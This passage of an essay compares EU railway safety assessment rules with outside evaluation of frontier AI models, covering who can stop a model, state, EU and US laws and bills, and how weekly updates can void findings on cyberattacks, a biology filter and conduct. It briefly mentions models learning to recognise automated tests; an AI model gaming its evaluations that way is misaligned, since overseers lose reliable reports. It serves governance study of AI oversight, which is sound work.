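The Hong Kong collision is a reason to ask whether the evaluator's remit covers tests and internal use as well as public release. If it does, the evaluator should state in each serious finding which activities must stop and what evidence would allow them to resume. A finding such as "The development process is weak" is too vague, because a developer can respond by postponing the release while its staff continue the riskiest tests. Before the work begins, the evaluator should also negotiate the right to take an unresolved finding to the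 developer's board and to any regulator.

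## Acting on the report and reassessing after a change

The assessor's warnings in Hong Kong did not oblige MTR to stop its drills, and a European assessment body could not have forced it to stop either. Under Article 15 of Regulation 402/2013, the proposer decides whether and how to take the report's conclusions into account. The proposer also gives its own change "safety acceptance", the status that ends the process.

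### How a proposer disagrees

A proposer that rejects one of the assessment body's conclusions must justify and document its decision. Suppose the body finds an interlocking's backup power supply too unreliable, and the railway proposing the change disagrees. The body marks the finding as disputed in its report, and the railway writes down its reasons. Under Article 16, the railway must then declare in writing that it controls every identified hazard to an acceptable level. If the power supply later fails and trains collide, investigators will have the warning, the railway's reasons and its declaration.

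Jovicic adds that the railway must monitor whether its measures work in practice. Jovicic also thinks such disputes should not occur if the assessment body works on the project from the start. That seems optimistic, because two competent teams can understand a risk equally well and still disagree about whether to accept it.

The outside assessor has less formal power than the project's own validator, who can block a software release. One advantage of this arrangement is that the railway cannot blame the assessor for its own decision to go ahead.

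### Permission to enter service

The report still matters because the national safety authority relies on the proposer's declaration when it authorises new signalling. The authority can demand more checks only if it demonstrates a substantial safety risk. A notified body has more freedom when the EU's technical specifications require a risk assessment, because it can reject the declaration if it justifies and documents its doubts about the assumptions or results.

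A significant change to staffing or procedures may not need permission to enter service. In that case, the proposer's declaration is the last step, and during its regular supervision the authority later checks whether the railway applied the regulation properly.

### Conditions for the operator

A favourable report often depends on application conditions. For example, an interlocking may be safe only if maintenance staff test its backup power every six months. The supplier cannot carry out these tests, so the railway has to agree to do them.

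CENELEC requires a release note to accompany the data that adapt the software to a particular station. The note lists the application conditions, any restrictions on use, and the compatible software and hardware versions. The installed program must be able to display its version so that staff can check they have loaded the right one. The supplier must be able to trace where each release is in use.

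Operators must also pass warnings back when a safety measure proves inadequate. Anyone who discovers the problem must tell the proposer, who tells the company responsible for the measure. That company must then alert everyone affected, including other railways it knows use the same measure.

An operator can follow a condition and still be in danger, as the frozen screen on the Cambrian line showed.

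### Accepting a report elsewhere

Until about 2000, European countries had their own railway safety rules, and suppliers selling across borders often had to repeat their safety demonstrations. Mutual recognition is meant to end this duplication. Once a proposer has accepted a system under the regulation, an assessment body working on a later project may not question the earlier report on it.

The proposer must first show that the new railway will use the system for the same functions, in the same operating conditions and environment, and that both projects applied equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. If some conditions differ, the new assessment focuses on the differences. CENELEC has a similar rule for software. An assessor need not repeat another assessor's work, but must check that the software suits its new use and environment and that the earlier assessment confirmed a high enough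 safety integrity level.

These conditions would rule out many convenient uses of AI evaluations. A hospital could not rely on tests of a developer's public chat service if it planned to connect the same model to patients' records. A favourable report from one developer's evaluator would also be of little use to another developer with stricter limits on acceptable risk.

### When a change is significant

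If a change has no effect on safety, the proposer does not have to apply the regulation's risk management process. If it does affect safety, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant, unless national rules already determine this. The European Commission lists six criteria for this judgement, which also work fairly well for AI.

| Criterion | Question for an interlocking | Question for a frontier model |
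|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | What is the worst credible accident, given the other protection in place? | What is the worst credible harm, given the safeguards outside the model? |
| Novelty | Is this new to railways, or to this railway? | Is this new to the field, or to this developer? |
| Complexity | How complicated is the change? | How many tools, models and products does it involve? |
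| Monitoring | Can staff notice a problem in service and intervene? | Can the developer see how people use the model and intervene? |
| Reversibility | Can the railway return to the old system? | Can the developer restore the old version? |
| Additionality | Which recent changes did the railway treat as not significant? | What else has the developer changed since the last evaluation? |

A model with published weights does badly on monitoring and reversibility, because the developer cannot see how people use their copies and cannot take those copies back. The same update is therefore more significant for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on the developer's computers.

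The Commission gives no scores or weights for the criteria, so two railways could reach different decisions about the same change. A proposer also saves time and money by calling a change non-significant, and the assessment body does not review that decision. The proposer must keep a written justification, which the national safety authority can check, and railways must summarise these decisions in their annual safety reports. Jovicic explains that the proposer must still assess the risk of a non-significant change that affects safety. The proposer avoids only the full process and the independent assessment.

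### Changing software

The assessor has a larger role when a supplier changes existing software. Before starting work, the supplier must decide whether the change is major or minor and record its reasons. At safety integrity levels 1 to 4, the assessor evaluates this decision. EN 50716 applies in full to older software only after a major change, but its maintenance rules cover every change.

The supplier must also state in an impact analysis how much checking, validation and assessment needs to be repeated. It then returns to the stage of development that the change affects and repeats every later stage. A new requirement for locking points would mean revisiting the design, code and tests, while correcting a mistake in one line of code might require only new code and tests.

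If there are several changes, the analysis must cover their cumulative effect. Suppose an interlocking responds in 200 milliseconds and the limit is 500. One update that adds 40 milliseconds keeps it within the limit, but eight such updates raise the response time to 520 milliseconds. CENELEC notes that several changes together may require a complete retest. When installing a new release, the supplier must have a way to return to the previous one.

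### Who can stop a model after a bad evaluation

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer disagrees. In most places, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside evaluation or official permission. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Releasing a model after a bad evaluation could break the law if the release violated the developer's own framework or the developer misled the public about the risk. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes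 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not give state officials the power to stop that use.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed banned releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

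The EU has the strongest powers of the three. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its role resembles that of a national safety authority, except that developers do not need its authorisation before release. A bad evaluation may lead the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it gives the Commission little control over a model that a developer uses only internally.

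The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to update their risk assessment if a model changes materially, for example through further training or new tools. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. This is close to the railway approach, although the developer decides which changes are material.

### Bills before the US Congress

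The main federal bill on evaluation is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which draws on the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require developers to arrange independent audits, report incidents and keep assessing risk, with duties that depend on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors also want national standards instead of differing state rules. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

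A separate House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

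The evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that they could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act includes standards and licensing. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Railways use accreditation to limit assessors' temptation to compete this way.

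Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

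Anthropic calls these policies sensible. One argument for involving a court is that an official with the power to stop a company's main product could misuse that power for political reasons. A railway authority also has to show a substantial risk before it can demand more checks. But signalling stays out of service until the authority approves it. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay available until a court blocked it, so any delay in the decision would favour release.

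The word "imminent" is also a problem. If a model created a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 1,000 people, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year. A railway would treat that as a serious hazard, but a court might not consider the attack imminent.

Licensing would also help courts decide how much weight to give an evaluator's report. A judge has good reason not to defer to evaluators who certified themselves, but could reasonably give more weight to one that had proved its competence.

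Anthropic's draft would override state frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would too, according to Hashim, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The EU also replaced many sets of rail rules with one, but it kept revising the common rules. It replaced its 2009 risk regulation in 2013 and amended the new one in 2015. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

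Hashim strongly criticizes the draft overall but prefers its provisions on security, loss of containment and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop.

### A month of updates

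Whoever has the power to stop a model also needs to know whether the latest evaluation still applies to it. Suppose an outside evaluator finishes testing a model at the end of March and reports three findings:

- **Cyberattacks.** The model completed none of 50 realistic attacks, with its safeguards off, the evaluator's own prompts and no internet access.
- **Filter.** A separate program that reads users' requests blocked all 3,000 dangerous biology requests.
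- **Conduct.** In 1,000 simulated office tasks, without the filter, the model never took an action that its instructions ruled out.

The developer makes one change a week in April. The table shows the effect of each change on its own.

| Change | Cyberattacks | Filter | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Still holds | Still holds | Lapses |
| Web browser | Lapses | Holds only for requests that users type | Lapses |
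| Looser filter | Still holds | Lapses | Still holds |
| Retrained weights | Lapses | Still holds | Lapses |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. In the new one, the developer tells the model to finish tasks without asking for confirmation, which could easily change how it behaves. The finding on cyberattacks still holds because the evaluator did not use the developer's prompt. The developer could reasonably call this change minor, because it can restore the old prompt in minutes and rerun the office tasks automatically.

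The browser doesn't change the model's weights, but it lets the model look up published attack code, which it could not do in the evaluator's tests. A dangerous biology request could also reach the model through a web page, which the filter does not check. In railway terms, the system has a new operating environment, so the earlier report does not carry over. The cyberattack finding could have remained valid if the evaluator had allowed internet access in those tests. Evaluators can keep their results valid for longer by testing with more tools than the developer currently offers.

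The developer loosens the filter because it has been blocking biology students. The filter scores each request from 0 to 100, and the developer raises the blocking threshold from 50 to 70. The evaluator kept the scores from March and finds that 240 of the 3,000 dangerous requests scored between 50 and 70. The new threshold would let that 8% through, so the evaluator can reject the old finding without running another test. If the developer had lowered the threshold instead, the finding would still hold, because the filter would block everything it had blocked before.

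The new weights come from extra training on programming. CENELEC's rule for new versions of software tools lets a supplier reuse evidence from an earlier version if it can show that the new one is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults, for instance by credibly identifying what changed. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a retrained model. Training on programming may make it better at cyberattacks, and may also affect its conduct in office tasks. The evaluator can therefore reuse its tests but has to run them again. The filter still recognises the same requests, but each one it misses may matter more if the model has become more capable.

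By the end of April, users have a model that programs better, can use a browser, has a looser filter and is instructed not to ask for confirmation. The evaluator needs to test that combination, not just each change separately against the March version, because the changes could together enable an attack that none would enable alone. Each earlier combination was also in public use for a week, so the developer should have decided before each release what it needed to retest.

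### Are releases too frequent?

The strongest argument against copying the railway process is that AI systems may change too often for it. Brundage and colleagues accept that they may change far more often than products in other regulated industries, and that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer changed its system four times a month and every change were assessed, it would need 48 assessments a year. Even at $300,000 each, the lowest estimate Brundage and colleagues give for a limited audit, these would cost over $14 million. Time would be a bigger problem than money, since an evaluation that takes a month cannot keep up with weekly changes.

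Audits at fixed intervals would not solve this. The draft Great American AI Act required an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At the same pace, the developer would make 24 changes between audits.

But railways do not carry out a full assessment after every change either. They require someone to decide how much to repeat and to record why. In the April example, the evaluator could answer the filter question from existing data, and the developer could automatically rerun the conduct test for the new prompt. Only the browser and the new weights needed much additional work.

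A developer could also offer **fixed versions**, kept unchanged for customers who need the evaluation to stay valid. This suits a hospital that prefers a predictable model to the newest one. But a fixed version keeps its known weaknesses. If someone finds a way around its safeguards, the developer must either leave the weakness in place or make a change that may invalidate the evaluation. Railways have the same problem with faulty software, and CENELEC requires temporary measures to control the risk while the supplier investigates. An AI developer could likewise switch off a tool until the evaluator has checked the repair.

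**Conditions of use** make an evaluation less sensitive to change. If a report covers a model only when it has no internet access, adding a browser to another product does not affect the report. But conditions help only if someone can enforce them. A developer can block internet access in its own service, but it cannot ensure that a customer's staff read every letter they approve. The railway rule against assigning a requirement to a company that cannot control it would exclude many of the conditions in developers' terms of use.

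Brundage and colleagues favour continuous review. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change quickly. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers. After a material change, the certificate would be downgraded or carry a warning until someone had reviewed the change. This would suit AI better than an annual report, but automated tests become less useful if developers train models to pass them or models learn to recognise them.

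Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification. Until there is one, a cautious rule would be to treat findings about a model's abilities and behavior as expired whenever its weights change or it gains a tool the evaluator did not test. The developer could classify other changes itself, but the evaluator should review those decisions, as an assessor does under EN 50716.

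This would still slow some releases. If a developer retrains its model faster than anyone can evaluate it, the evaluator cannot vouch for the current version. A railway in that position would keep using the old version until the assessor had finished assessing the new one.
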